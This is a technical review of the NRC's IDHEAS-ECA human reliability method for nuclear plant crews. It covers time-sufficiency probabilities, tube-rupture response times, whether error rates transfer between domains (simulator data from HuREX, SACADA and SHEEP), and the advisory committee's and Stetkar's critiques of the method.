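A crew can judge everything correctly and still finish too late. IDHEAS-ECA calculates the probability of running out of time (Pt) separately from the probability of a cognitive error (Pc), then combines the two as independent chances of failure. To calculate Pt, the analyst assumes that people work at a normal pace without complications, and estimates how likely they are to need more time than the plant allows. To calculate Pc, the analyst assumes that there is enough time, but includes time pressure as a context factor because a short deadline can also cause mistakes.

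The two problems call for different evidence and remedies. To estimate whether a crew has enough time, engineers can calculate how quickly a tank drains, and instructors can time crews in a simulator. A larger tank would give a crew more time but would not help operators who trust a faulty gauge.

### Where Pt and Pc overlap

The same mistake can be counted in both Pc and Pt, even though IDHEAS assigns mistakes made in a hurry to Pc and lateness to Pt. IDHEAS defines the time needed as the time a crew takes when it makes no cognitive errors, but Chang acknowledges that the response times the NRC has analyzed include crews that did make them. A crew that opens the wrong procedure and later returns to the right one appears slow in the timing data, which raises Pt. If the mistake is also in the error data, it raises Pc as well.

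In the US simulator study, four crews faced a complicated tube rupture that began with a loss of feedwater. They isolated the damaged steam generator after 11.2, 24.5, 33.0 and 94.5 minutes. In the draft database, Xing and colleagues attribute the longest time to cognitive failures and exclude it, which lowers the mean from 40.8 to 22.9 minutes. This fits the definition of time needed, but excluding a slow crew is safe only if its errors are counted elsewhere. The crew did eventually isolate the steam generator, so if someone recorded its response as a success, the delay would be missing from Pc too.

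Some conditions also affect both probabilities. The IDHEAS-ECA guidance by Xing and colleagues lists fatigue, unfamiliar scenarios and staffing among the things that can lengthen a response, and all three are context factors in Pc. A tired operator can be both slower and less accurate, so including fatigue in both probabilities is not double counting in itself. But the same crews may tend to fail in both ways, and if they do, treating the failures as independent overstates the total. The overstatement can't exceed a factor of two. If Pc and Pt are both 0.01, the total is 0.0199 when the failures are independent, and it can't fall below 0.01 however much they overlap.

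Even when two scenarios both allow enough time for an action, an operator who makes an early mistake may have hours to notice it in one and no chance in the other. According to Chang, the guidance doesn't make clear whether the error probabilities already account for the chances to correct mistakes during a long scenario.

### From two distributions to one probability

Crews work at different speeds, and the time available varies with the state of the plant. The analyst therefore describes each time with a probability distribution and calculates

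Pt = P(T_needed > T_available) = ∫₀^∞ [1 − F(t)] f(t) dt

Here f(t) is the probability density of the time available, and 1 − F(t) is the probability that the crew needs longer than t. The integral weights the chance of missing each possible deadline by how likely that deadline is, then adds up the results. This assumes the time available and the time needed are independent.

If both distributions are normal, the integral reduces to

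Pt = 1 − Φ[(μ_available − μ_needed) / √(σ²_available + σ²_needed)]

where μ is a mean, σ is a standard deviation, and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Suppose crews need 10 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and have 15 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The average margin is 5 minutes, and the standard deviation of the margin is √(2² + 1²) = √5, or 2.24 minutes. The margin is therefore 5/√5 = 2.24 standard deviations, and Pt is about 0.013.

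If the standard deviation of the time needed doubles to 4 minutes, the margin falls to 5/√17 = 1.21 standard deviations and Pt rises to about 0.11. Running out of time becomes about nine times as likely, even though the average crew is no slower. Making every crew two minutes slower, with the original spread, would have raised Pt to only 0.09.

A normal distribution is not ideal for crews' completion times. With a mean of 10 minutes and a standard deviation of 4, it implies that 0.6 percent of crews have negative times. It is also symmetrical, whereas most crews' times cluster around a typical value and a few are much longer.

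### How analysts estimate the two times

NUREG-2256, the IDHEAS-ECA guidance, allows any distribution for the time available and the time needed. The IDHEAS-ECA software offers the normal, lognormal, gamma and Weibull distributions, and a curve that the analyst defines with five percentiles. The analyst can enter a single fixed value for the time available but not for the time needed, which Xing and colleagues expect always to vary. They recommend the lognormal distribution for the time needed because it has a long upper tail and fit best when Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tested four distributions on simulator data from the Electric Power Research Institute. They found too little information to recommend a distribution for the time available, so they suggest starting with the lognormal and then trying the others.

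The time available runs from when operators receive and acknowledge the cue to when the plant crosses a safety limit. Analysts can estimate it with computer simulations, expert judgment or simple calculations, such as dividing a tank's volume by the rate of flow out of it. They should also allow for earlier actions in the same scenario, because a crew that was slow at those has less time left.

The time needed includes everything until the plant reaches the required condition. If operators have to cool the reactor to a certain temperature, it includes the cooling time, which can continue long after they open the valves. Analysts can collect times from simulator records and interviews, or add up the time for each cognitive function and consider what might change the total. In one example, people need 30 minutes to put a portable generator into use, or 40 if they are less experienced. If half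 the crews finish within 30 minutes and 95 percent within 40, those are the 50th and 95th percentiles of the time needed.

An analyst with only one estimate can treat it as the median and set the 95th percentile at 1.585 times that value. This ratio comes from actions inside control rooms, and Xing and colleagues warn that times may vary more outside them. The generator example's ratio of 1.33 therefore looks too low, since people set up portable generators outside the control room.

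Another example in the guidance shows how much the choice of distribution matters. The time needed is lognormal, with a median of 20 minutes and a 95th percentile of 24. The time available is either fixed at 30 minutes or varies, with a median of 30 minutes and a 95th percentile of 35.

| Distribution of time available | Pt |
|---|---|
| Lognormal | 0.0029 |
| Gamma | 0.0029 |
| Normal | 0.0059 |
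| Weibull | 0.025 |
| Fixed at 30 minutes | 0.00013 |

The four distributions of the time available agree at the median and the 95th percentile but differ at the low end, and crews run out of time when they have unusually little of it. The 5th percentile is about 23 minutes for the fitted Weibull distribution and 26 for the lognormal. Analysts would therefore do better to estimate the 5th percentile than the 95th.

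Xing and colleagues caution that treating the time available as fixed makes Pt too low. In this example, Pt is 22 times lower than with the lognormal distribution. Chang still proposes fixed values as an interim solution for conventional risk models, because little is known about how the time available varies.

The spread of the time needed, measured as the ratio of its 95th percentile to its median, matters even more. If both times are lognormal and the medians stay at 20 and 30 minutes, raising this ratio from 1.2 to 1.585 increases Pt from about 0.003 to 0.085. A ratio of 2, which Chang considers a reasonable bound for long actions, gives 0.17. The highest ratio in the Electric Power Research Institute's data, 6, would give 0.36. Ratios were largest for short control-room actions, such as those under 20 minutes. But these data include crews that made cognitive errors, so an analyst who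 uses a very wide spread may count those errors twice.

### Response times in tube ruptures

The best evidence on how long crews need concerns ruptured steam generator tubes, because crews have dealt with them in real plants as well as in simulators. The figures below give the time from the rupture until the crew isolated the damaged steam generator. They come from the draft by Xing and colleagues and are unverified.

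| Crews | Mean (minutes) | Standard deviation (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Six real events with large leaks | 18.5 | 5.5 |
| Korean simulator, Combustion Engineering design (23 crews) | 19.8 | 3.0 |
| Korean simulator, Westinghouse design (6 crews) | 13.8 | 3.6 |
| US study, basic version (3 crews) | 19.0 | 3.5 |
| Halden, basic version (14 crews) | 15.9 | 3.6 |
| US study, complicated version (3 crews, slowest excluded) | 22.9 | 11.0 |
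| Halden, complicated version (14 crews) | 26.9 | 6.4 |

The mean time for the real events lies within the range for the basic simulator versions, which supports using simulators to estimate typical times for a familiar accident. The real times varied more, perhaps because the events happened at different plants with different leaks, while each group of simulator crews faced a single scenario. An analyst who took the spread from one simulator study could therefore underestimate Pt.

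In two other real events, with leaks of less than 130 gallons per minute, crews took 40 and 58 minutes. Earlier researchers blamed ambiguous conditions. Xing and colleagues suggest that the operators may have felt less urgency because the plant was changing slowly. If so, crews work faster when they have less time, and the two distributions are not independent. Combining the slow responses to small leaks with the short deadlines of large ones would then overstate Pt.

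A simulator study by Park and colleagues supports this explanation less. Its four crews averaged 13 seconds per procedure instruction in urgent scenarios and 12 seconds in less urgent ones, although their times varied more in the less urgent ones. Two small leaks and four crews are too little evidence to settle the question.

Response times are also easy to misread. The published task times for the Korean Westinghouse crews added up to about 5.5 minutes. Xing and colleagues thought this was suspiciously short and asked the researchers, who explained that the figures left out the time between tasks. The correct mean was 13.8 minutes.

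The draft's timing also starts three minutes too early in its entry on the four US crews that stopped the reactor coolant pumps. These crews had lost the water that cools plant components and the water that protects the pumps' seals, and also had to start another pump to restore water to the seals. The draft gives a mean of 9.6 minutes from reactor shutdown to stopping the coolant pumps, but the times it lists average 9.8 minutes from the start of the scenario, or 6.8 minutes from the shutdown.

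This difference could change an analyst's conclusion. If the deadline is fixed at 10 minutes after shutdown and times are normally distributed with the draft's standard deviation of 1.5 minutes, a mean of 9.6 minutes gives a Pt of 0.39, while a mean of 6.8 minutes gives 0.016. The entry also doesn't list when any crew started the other pump, so an analyst can't tell from it how long the whole action takes.

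### Conditions that slow people down

Another table in the draft lists conditions that change how long a task takes. One entry is a study in which Berg and colleagues had 169 people pair Bluetooth devices by reading, comparing and confirming numbers, with no time limit. The participants were mostly male college students with technical backgrounds. The task took 35 seconds on average without distraction, 88 seconds with a static red display, and 90 seconds with a flickering one.

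The experiment doesn't show how distraction would affect a longer task, because everyone performed the same short one. If distraction multiplies the time needed by 2.5, a 20-minute response becomes 50 minutes. If it adds a fixed delay of just under a minute, the response takes about 21 minutes.

Other entries cover tasks more like those people might do outside a control room. Army maintenance crews took 73.5 minutes to replace a tank's transmission in ordinary uniform and 125.9 minutes in protective clothing. Two firefighters took about 23 minutes to complete the essential tasks at a low-hazard building fire, while four took 16 minutes.

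The effect can also depend on the task. In an experiment by Speier and colleagues, interruptions lengthened complex decisions from 608 to 761 seconds but shortened simple ones from 110 to 91 seconds, so a single multiplier for interruptions would be wrong for at least one kind of decision. Xing and colleagues had entered only a few such studies and wanted to identify the most important conditions before adding more.

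### Progress on the guidance

The NRC plans separate guidance on estimating these times, called IDHEAS-TIME. As part of an evaluation of IDHEAS-ECA, the NRC paid Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to examine ways of determining Pt. In April 2024, the NRC published the laboratory's considerations for the guidance as Research Information Letter 2024-03. NRC staff also analyzed additional response times from Halden's simulator. In October 2024, Chang described the guidance as still under development.

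The NRC had few response times from outside control rooms, where people would set up portable pumps and generators. It also had little information on how the time available varies, partly because operators can change it, for example by adjusting feedwater flow. Chang thinks dynamic risk models, which simulate the crew and the plant together, may handle this better than two separate distributions.

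## Whether error rates carry from one domain to another

IDHEAS uses error rates from pilots, pharmacists and students to estimate how often reactor operators will fail. This rests on the claim that if two tasks use the same cognitive function under the same attributes, the error rate of one informs the error rate of the other. "Informs" can mean three things, each of which needs different evidence.

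The strongest meaning is that the absolute rate transfers. With *f* for the function, *a* for the attributes, and *d₁* and *d₂* for two domains, this says

P(error | f, a, d₁) = P(error | f, a, d₂)

A weaker meaning is that the relative effect of a factor transfers. If *a₀* stands for the same conditions without the factor, then

P(error | f, a, d₁) / P(error | f, a₀, d₁) = P(error | f, a, d₂) / P(error | f, a₀, d₂)

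The weakest is that only the list of relevant factors transfers. Both ratios are then above 1, but they may differ in size.

Relative effects can carry from one domain to another even when the underlying error rates do not, as happened in the two experiments on interrupted procedures.

| What transfers | Evidence needed | What depends on it in IDHEAS-ECA |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute rate | Similar rates in both domains, with the same definition of error, counts of attempts and a full record of the context | Lowest and base HEPs |
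| Relative effect | Similar ratios in both domains, each based on error rates with and without the factor | Weights |
| Relevance of a factor | Signs that the factor contributes to errors in both domains | The list of 20 factors |

### Students and operators on three kinds of simulator

The most direct tests come from within nuclear power. HuREX (Human Reliability Data Extraction), the Korean database, records licensed crews training on full-scope simulators, which reproduce a whole control room. The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute sorts the crews' work into 22 task types, such as checking an alarm or adjusting a valve, and counts the errors and opportunities for error in each. Its data on digital control rooms come from 165 training runs between 2017 and 2019.

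Full-scope simulators and licensed crews are expensive, so Idaho National Laboratory started the Simplified Human Error Experimental Program (SHEEP), which mostly uses students and simpler simulators. *A framework to collect human reliability analysis data for nuclear power plants* (Park, Boring and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with Rancor, a simplified plant that one person runs on a laptop. Twenty professional operators from Korean plants and twenty nuclear engineering students each ran six scenarios after two to three hours of training. The experimenters counted errors by HuREX's rules, which makes the results easier to compare with HuREX data.

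*Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability* (Park, Boring and Ulrich, 2024) adds results from the Compact Nuclear Simulator (CNS), which also has a single user but is more complex and models a Westinghouse reactor. SHEEP participants worked from paper procedures, so for procedure-related tasks the comparison uses HuREX data from older, analog control rooms.

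| Participants | Opportunities | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students on Rancor | 8,307 | 78 | 0.0094 |
| Operators on Rancor | 8,368 | 54 | 0.0065 |
| Students on the CNS | 9,048 | 86 | 0.0095 |
| Operators on the CNS | 9,360 | 28 | 0.0030 |
| Licensed crews in HuREX | 31,962 | 189 | 0.0059 |

These overall rates differ by a factor of little more than three, but each combines easy and hard tasks, so their similarity may not mean that absolute rates transfer. The next table covers only professional operators and separates three kinds of control task, all of which would fall under action execution in IDHEAS.

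| Task | Rancor | CNS | HuREX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating a simple control, such as opening a valve | 2 in 1,323 (0.0015) | 8 in 1,041 (0.0077) | 37 in 2,762 (0.013) |
| Setting a control to a chosen value | 17 in 565 (0.030) | 0 in 274 | 4 in 87 (0.046) |
| Controlling a changing process, such as cooling the reactor | 15 in 43 (0.35) | 1 in 128 (0.008) | 29 in 556 (0.052) |

Across the three tasks combined, operators had an error rate of 0.018 on Rancor and 0.021 in HuREX. These rates are close only because differences in opposite directions averaged out. The Rancor rate was about nine times lower than the HuREX rate for simple controls and nearly seven times higher for controlling a changing process.

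Differences between rows are consistent with IDHEAS, which allows tasks with the same function to have different error rates if their attributes differ. Differences within a row are more troubling. Operators controlling a changing process made errors about 45 times as often on Rancor as on the CNS, though Rancor is the simpler simulator. Some feature of the interface or the procedures may explain this, but an analyst would have to know which feature before applying either rate to a real control room.

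In their 2022 article, Park and colleagues report that error rates in Rancor and HuREX differ by a factor of at most about 60. The largest difference is for wrong actions, as opposed to omitted ones, by students controlling a changing process. The article gives HuREX's rate for this type of error as 0.0085, but 9 errors in 556 opportunities is 0.016, the value in the 2024 report. The corrected rate reduces the factor to about 31. The comparison leaves out task types for which one source recorded no errors, because they have no finite ratio.

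### How much training matters

Across all tasks, students made errors about 1.5 times as often as operators on Rancor and 3.2 times as often on the CNS. The 95 percent intervals for these ratios would be 1.0 to 2.1 and 2.1 to 4.9 if errors were independent. The real intervals are wider because the same people contributed many of the opportunities for error.

These ratios vary much less than the absolute rates for particular tasks, but they aren't constant. When working through procedures on Rancor, students made 15 errors and operators made 18, in nearly the same number of opportunities. On the CNS, students made about five times as many errors per opportunity as operators. A weight for inexperience taken from Rancor would therefore be too low for the CNS.

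Operators made fewer errors on the CNS, perhaps because it resembles the plants they know, while the students' error rate hardly changed, so the overall ratio grew. In the driver study from the draft database, the ratio fell from 1.75 at low complexity to 1.28 at high complexity. IDHEAS-ECA treats the ratio as constant, which the operator and student experiment suggests would understate the effect of inexperience on harder tasks and the driver study suggests would overstate it.

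The measured effect of training on detection is modest. In HuREX's closest category, information gathering, students in the two SHEEP simulators combined made 31 errors in 6,869 opportunities, and operators made 12 in 7,032. The students' error rate was 2.6 times the operators', with an interval of about 1.4 to 5.1. If an expert panel judged that poor training made detection errors ten times as likely, these results would be evidence against that judgment. They wouldn't be conclusive, because students with relevant coursework and three hours of practice may be better prepared than the people the panel had in mind.

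Students differ most from operators in diagnosis. On the CNS, students made 10 errors in 50 attempts to diagnose a fault or judge the plant's overall state. Operators made none in 47, and HuREX crews made 1 in 209. No single conversion factor from students to operators would therefore suit both diagnosis and detection. Rancor can supply data for only 12 of HuREX's 22 task types, none of which involves diagnosis.

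### Errors that people correct

An error rate also depends on whether it includes errors that people later correct, as HuREX's rates do. In digital control rooms, crews made 27 errors in gathering information and corrected 15, so counting only uncorrected errors would cut that rate by more than half. They made 77 errors in execution and corrected 10, so the same change would cut that rate by about 13%. An analyst therefore can't use one factor to convert between the two ways of counting.

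Real crews can also catch one another's mistakes, whereas SHEEP participants worked alone. Excluding actions that no procedure called for, operators corrected 12 of 52 errors on Rancor and 3 of 27 on the CNS. Students corrected 6 of 68 on Rancor and none of 82 on the CNS. Some participants on Rancor noticed a mistake within seconds. On the CNS, all three corrections came when a later step repeated the task or led the operator back to the affected system. Such corrections depend on how often a procedure brings the operator back to the same equipment, which a task in another industry may never do.

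The draft database corrects for such differences by dividing an error rate by 5 if no colleague checked the work. The effect appears smaller in HuREX, where self-checking and checks by colleagues together reduced errors in digital control rooms by a factor of 2.25 in information gathering and 1.15 in execution. The comparison is imperfect because HuREX does not record mistakes that a colleague stops before they happen. But if the true effect is closer to HuREX's, dividing by 5 makes the resulting HEP too low.

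Some older assumptions about self-checking seem even more optimistic. In the Cause-Based Decision Tree method, an analyst can multiply an error probability by 0.1 for self-review, which assumes that people catch nine in ten of their own mistakes. Park and colleagues conclude that such multipliers may need adjusting.

### What counts as an error, and out of how many attempts

HuREX counts "unsafe acts", behavior that could directly or indirectly make the plant less safe. Even with the same rules, the simplified simulators produced a different mix of unsafe acts. On Rancor, wrong actions outnumbered omissions by 74 to 4 among students and 38 to 16 among operators. In HuREX, omissions outnumbered wrong actions by 131 to 58. They still led by 65 to 37 when tasks that Rancor can't reproduce were left out, so the missing tasks don't account for the reversal.

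Park and colleagues suggest that a simple system gives people less to forget but may encourage them to break rules. For example, two students and one operator moved to the next step of a start-up procedure before the reactor had reached the required 20 percent. Someone who does this may still complete the start-up safely, and a PRA would then count it as a success, because the criterion is whether people achieved the goal in time.

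According to NRC's *A Formalized Approach for the Collection of HRA Data*, from 2014, the success criteria for the same action differ between accident sequences, which is one reason findings from one simulator study often don't apply to another. The document proposes measuring how close each crew came to the limit at which the action would fail. Analysts could then compare crews at different plants by the share of the available time they used. This works for starting feed and bleed, but a pharmacist choosing between two similar packages has no obvious margin to measure.

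The number of attempts can be just as uncertain. Accident rankings usually lack it, and some kinds of error have no natural number of attempts. On Rancor, students took 10 actions that no procedure called for. The 2022 article gives no error rate for these actions, while the 2024 report divides them by all 8,307 opportunities in the experiment and gets 0.0012. Dividing by hours of operation would be just as reasonable. A longer procedure would add opportunities and so lower the published rate, even if people took such actions as often as before.

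### Professional strategies and missing context

Laboratory participants may also lack habits that protect professionals. Park and colleagues compared automatic and manual control in Rancor's start-up scenarios. Under automatic control, participants set a target and the simulator moved the control rods. They still had to keep the core temperature below 399°C, or the reactor would shut down. Many students stopped watching the temperature while the automation was working.

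Students' estimated error rate was about 4 times as high on tasks involving automation as on manual tasks, and operators' was 1.7 times as high. Only the students' result was statistically significant, and only at the lenient 10 percent level. Park and colleagues suggest that expertise may cancel the harm, but operators' estimated error rate was also higher with automation, so the data don't show that it was harmless for them. An analyst who applied a weight for automation based on students to operators could still overstate its effect considerably.

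In other cases the strategy may be the same, but a table listing only the function and the number of errors would leave out something important about the work. HuREX crews made 4 errors in 71 moves from one procedure step to another, a rate about 28 times that of operators on the CNS, who made 6 in 3,038. Park and colleagues attribute differences in tasks of this kind largely to what the procedures contain. Rancor's procedures, for example, include instructions to move to another step more often than real ones do.

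The design of the workplace can matter as much. Xing and Chang cite NRC estimates that the chance of error at local control stations is 0.02 under ideal conditions and 0.57 with poor interfaces and work spread over several locations. Even a record that describes an interface as "poor" may not be precise enough. They say a factor has little effect while conditions are good, and errors then increase as conditions get worse. "Poor" can refer to any point on that rise, so two accurate studies of poor interfaces can report very different weights.

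### Comparing SACADA with HuREX

SACADA and HuREX should be an easy case for carrying error rates across, because both record licensed crews in simulator training. *SACADA and HuREX part 2* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2022) discusses joint work by NRC and Korean researchers on using both to estimate error probabilities. The counts given earlier also allow a rough comparison.

HuREX and SACADA seem to agree on error rates for simple detection. HuREX has 1 error in 1,387 opportunities to check an alarm and 19 in 9,572 opportunities to check an indicator. The draft database's rates for these tasks, which apparently come from SACADA, are about 3 and 1.7 times as high, but they are based on only seven errors, so chance could explain both differences.

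For diagnosis, however, the rates differ widely. In SACADA, operators performed unsatisfactorily in 8 of 69 diagnosis tasks, about 24 times HuREX's rate of 1 in 209. The difference is too large to attribute to chance. The SACADA figure covers only scenarios classed as anomalies, so the context may have been harder. Instructors may also mark performance as unsatisfactory when it doesn't amount to an unsafe act. Until someone separates these explanations, neither rate can be used in place of the other, even though the function and the profession are the same.

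### Fitting existing data to the method

In 2015, Liao and colleagues started from the fourteen failure modes of the at-power method and explored whether existing data could supply probabilities for its decision trees. This is demanding because each path through a tree stands for one way of failing in one combination of conditions. They worked through two examples and identified five major technical challenges, which they think reflect general problems with current human performance data as well as the needs of IDHEAS.

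Studies fit the five broad failure modes of IDHEAS-ECA more easily, but a match is then less informative about the error rate. In the German maintenance data, for example, staff made one error in 490 when operating a circuit breaker, and one in 33 when connecting a cable between a test facility and a control cabinet. Both tasks are action execution at nuclear plants, but their error rates differ by a factor of about 15. Either rate can be used elsewhere only if context attributes account for the whole difference.

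### The NRC staff's reply

Xing and Chang reviewed part of the literature the NRC had collected and found that error rates were "generally convergent across different studies". In most studies of people doing two tasks at once, the error rate was one to two times higher than with a single task. They also found that controlled experiments and simulations of complex scenarios gave consistent results. They concluded that error rates from experiments could serve as a baseline for estimating HEPs in real work.

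The evidence they describe supports relative effects better than it supports a baseline error rate. Their example of convergence compares error rates with and without a second task. Even these relative effects vary widely in their slides from the same year, from almost no increase in errors to a 37-fold increase.

Their practical argument is stronger. Data on human reliability are rare, so analysts often have to use whatever sources exist, and Xing and Chang accept that someone must judge whether each source applies. Analysts who rejected data from other domains would still face this problem, because THERP's tables came mostly from non-nuclear experience between the early 1960s and the early 1980s, with much expert judgment. Park and colleagues point out that SPAR-H and other widely used methods are based on those tables. IDHEAS-DATA at least lists its sources and the context of each one.

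But data from another domain can mislead an analyst who treats them as more precise than they are. Suppose the only available error rate for controlling a changing process were the operators' 1 error in 128 on the CNS. Its 95 percent interval is about 0.0002 to 0.043, which excludes the HuREX rate of 0.052. If the analyst started instead from Rancor's 15 errors in 43, the interval would be about 0.21 to 0.51, far above the HuREX rate. Both intervals cover only chance variation within one experiment. Data from another domain are better than none if the analyst adds enough uncertainty to account for the change of people, equipment and definitions. These examples suggest that the added uncertainty can be a factor of ten or more.

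### Relative effects carry better than absolute rates

Absolute error rates for simple detection by trained nuclear operators agreed within a factor of about three. Rates for control tasks and diagnosis did not carry over, even between nuclear simulators. The differences in setting are larger when a rate comes from a pharmacy or a cockpit, and the published comparisons give no reason to expect it to carry over better. Such a rate can indicate a rough order of magnitude at best.

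The evidence for relative effects is more encouraging but doesn't support precise weights. Inexperience raised the overall error rate on both SHEEP simulators and among drivers, by factors between about 1.3 and 3.2, but its effect on procedure use ranged from none to fivefold. An analyst can reasonably borrow the direction of an effect and its approximate size, if the estimate of size is given a wide range. The list of relevant factors has the best support because it depends only on the direction of each effect.

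Base HEPs are therefore the least well supported part of IDHEAS-ECA, because they depend on absolute rates. They are also where it most needs support, since any error in a base HEP passes straight into the final probability. Base HEPs should come from nuclear data wherever possible, and Xing and colleagues adopted that order of preference in the draft.

None of these experiments compared a nuclear task with a task from another industry that had the same function and attributes. Analysts could use HuREX for such a test. They would predict its error rates using only the non-nuclear entries in IDHEAS-DATA, without seeing the Korean counts, and then check how many of the observed rates fell within the predicted ranges.

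## How the method has fared in review and use

The NRC built IDHEAS so that different analysts would arrive at similar error probabilities, and so that those probabilities would be closer to crews' actual error rates. Reviewers have written hundreds of pages about the method's logic, but there is much less evidence on whether it meets either aim.

### How closely analysts agree

NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (2021) is the transcript of a February 2021 meeting at which the developers made their case for IDHEAS to the agency's outside advisers. Jing Xing, one of the developers, said analysts get different answers because scenarios are uncertain, analysts have different habits and experience, and the methods themselves leave room for disagreement. She was confident that IDHEAS had improved on earlier methods, with clearer guidance, more specific context factors and a better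 account of why people fail. But she said it could not eliminate the uncertainty in scenarios or the differences between analysts. IDHEAS can have analysts write down their assumptions, so that a reviewer can see why two results differ.

This makes disagreements easier to explain, though not necessarily smaller. Committee member Dennis Bley said that when estimates differ by a couple of orders of magnitude, the analysts have often pictured different versions of the same scenario. For a total loss of feedwater, one analyst might assume working level indicators and another might assume stuck ones, and both estimates could be right. Bley wanted guidance on recognizing such cases and splitting the scenario where necessary.

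The best evidence from practice comes from the NRC working group that applied IDHEAS-ECA to the agency's plant models. Chang reports that its analysts found the guidance on dividing an action into critical tasks adequate. They had more trouble with the context factors, where they could not always tell whether an attribute applied and could not confidently choose a level on the ten-point scales. These choices can change the result considerably. For understanding and decisionmaking, rating information "largely incomplete" rather than "moderately incomplete" quadruples the error probability.

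The NRC responded by starting work on a desktop guide to make analysts more consistent. The 2024 account of this work gives no figures for how much the analysts' probabilities differed and mentions no trial in which separate teams applied IDHEAS-ECA to the same events.

### Comparisons with other estimates

IDHEAS-ECA changed the value for feed and bleed from 0.02 to 0.004, but this doesn't show that the new value is more accurate. It also isn't a clean comparison of two methods because, as the NRC acknowledges, its plant models contain no underlying human reliability analyses for such values, and one value often covers several different accident contexts.

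Bley pressed the developers on whether they had tested the method on portable emergency equipment. Xing said she had compared IDHEAS-ECA with the 2018 expert panel's estimates and found the numbers not far apart, but had not published the comparison. She also said the panel's estimates had been used only to verify the method. According to the draft database, however, the developers adjusted some values toward their benchmarks, including the panel's estimates.

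The panel's report is a weak benchmark. Bley found six tables with geometric means higher than the arithmetic means of the same estimates, which is impossible for positive numbers. Xing attributed this to possible calculation and data-entry errors. The committee also objected to how the report combined the experts' estimates. The staff replied that the experts could not or would not give full probability distributions, and had supplied only a low, a high and a most likely value.

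### What a decisive test would need

To test IDHEAS-ECA, several teams could apply it and several others could apply SPAR-H to the same events, without seeing one another's work or the crews' results. The US simulator study also had several teams apply each method it tested.

Two or three teams per method would be too few to measure reliably how much teams disagree. If disagreement is the standard deviation of the logarithms of the teams' estimates, and those logarithms are normally distributed, then with three teams and one event the 95 percent interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half the observed value to more than six times it. With ten teams, it runs from 0.7 to 1.8 times the observed value. Adding events would narrow the interval further, but by less than if each team's estimates were independent, because a cautious team is likely to be cautious about every event.

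Testing the estimates against crew performance requires difficult events. If the true probability of failure were 0.004, fourteen crews would all succeed 95 percent of the time. If it were 0.02, they would all succeed 75 percent of the time, so fourteen successes would barely help to choose between the two values. A better test would include events on which a substantial share of crews fail, and would check both how close each method's probabilities are and whether it ranks the events correctly.

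The scenarios should also be new. Sean Peters, who headed the NRC branch responsible for IDHEAS, told the committee that the developers had repeatedly tried IDHEAS-G on the US study's events while building it. Good predictions for those events would therefore be weak evidence of how well the method performs on unfamiliar ones.

### What the advisory committee endorsed

In November 2021, Chang and colleagues told a conference that the advisory committee had recommended IDHEAS-G for NRC use. The endorsement was limited, because IDHEAS-G supplies equations and parameters but no values for the parameters. In its letter of 30 March 2021, the committee said that it had not yet reviewed IDHEAS-ECA, the method that calculates the probabilities. It described the database as promising but "in rough condition" and hard to parse.

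Furstenau (2021) answered the letter for the staff in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Human Reliability Methods*. The committee's main technical objection was that it found no adequate basis for "two strong assumptions": that three base factors affect error much more than the others, and that the effects of several factors add together.

The staff defended the base factors with signal detection theory, which describes how people tell a signal from background noise. They added an explanation to IDHEAS-G that connects the theory's main components to information, familiarity and complexity. The explanation gives a reason to expect those three factors to matter, but it doesn't justify treating the other 17 differently.

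The staff promised that the database report would include a justification for adding the effects. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's review came out in 2023, after the NRC had published IDHEAS-G and IDHEAS-ECA. It found some support for addition but no precedent for separate base factors.

The committee's other requests were easier to meet. IDHEAS-G described its figures as linking the cognitive mechanisms to the steps of each function, but the figures showed no such links. The committee would have preferred better figures, but the staff changed the text instead because there were too many links to draw. The committee also worried that the software would let analysts click through an analysis without thinking about the scenario, and the staff agreed to add prompts where appropriate.

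### Stetkar's objections

John Stetkar, a risk consultant and former member of the committee, sent the NRC 224 pages of comments in 2019 and 2020. He praised much of the work, but several of his objections bear on whether analysts would use the method consistently.

The 2019 draft of IDHEAS-G had a function called "teamwork" that covered only work between teams. Stetkar (2019), in *Comments on Draft NUREG-2198*, called this "somewhat artificial", since most actions in a probabilistic risk assessment involve teamwork within a single crew. He also asked whether poor communication in a control room might be counted twice, under detection and under teamwork, when an event involved a second team. The NRC renamed the function "interteam coordination" but kept its scope.

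In *Comments on Draft NUREG-2198*, Stetkar (2020) also asked for a separate context factor for concern about safety. Operators may hesitate to enter a damaged area, or worry about injured colleagues and their own families. The revised draft mentioned these concerns under physical demands, but he thought they fitted better under stress. He also thought that tying them to one task could hide their influence on many decisions in the same scenario. The published list of 20 factors has no separate entry for them.

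The same comments criticized the draft's advice on describing a factor as, for example, good or poor. The draft told analysts to define each state and use it consistently, and Stetkar predicted that most readers would ask, "What do they expect me to do?" The working group's trouble with the ten-point scales suggests he was right.

Stetkar's longest set of comments, *Comments on RIL-2020-02* (2020), dealt with the 2020 version of IDHEAS-ECA, which uses five failure modes instead of the 68 detailed ones in IDHEAS-G. He understood the wish to simplify but feared that analysts would divide tasks less finely and overlook relevant context factors. The NRC kept the five. Its own analysts later struggled to decide when two of them applied, so 68 would probably have produced more disagreement. But the simulator records support Stetkar's concern. They suggest that crews miss cues more often when no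 procedure directs them to look, and IDHEAS-ECA uses the same failure mode for detection whether or not a procedure does so.

Stetkar also noticed that the diagram of the IDHEAS-ECA process left out its last step, uncertainty analysis, and that a table listed the step with blank entries. The diagram in the November 2021 slides by Chang and colleagues includes the step. In 2024, Chang wrote that IDHEAS-ECA required a sensitivity analysis but still gave no quantitative guidance on the uncertainty of an HEP. In 1983, THERP had already provided an uncertainty range for every HEP.

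Perhaps his most important objection was that the guidance seemed to treat the PRA model as fixed. An analyst would then estimate the probability of failure in the given scenario without looking for variations that could mislead the crew, such as the stuck indicators at Halden. He called the underlying division of labor between PRA and HRA analysts "archaic". IDHEAS-G includes advice on considering additional scenarios, but Stetkar had found it unclear in 2019, and the June 2020 draft left the relevant sections unchanged. If the guidance doesn't specify how far to search for such variations, some analysts will include them and others won't, which is the source of disagreement that Bley described.

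### Use at the NRC and in industry

By February 2021, NRC staff were using IDHEAS-ECA to analyze events, and Peters said this was becoming common practice. The agency planned to gradually replace SPAR-H with it. One obstacle is that NRC analysts have limited access to the plant-specific data and documents that a detailed analysis needs. Another is that the existing plant models don't provide an earlier human reliability analysis to start from.

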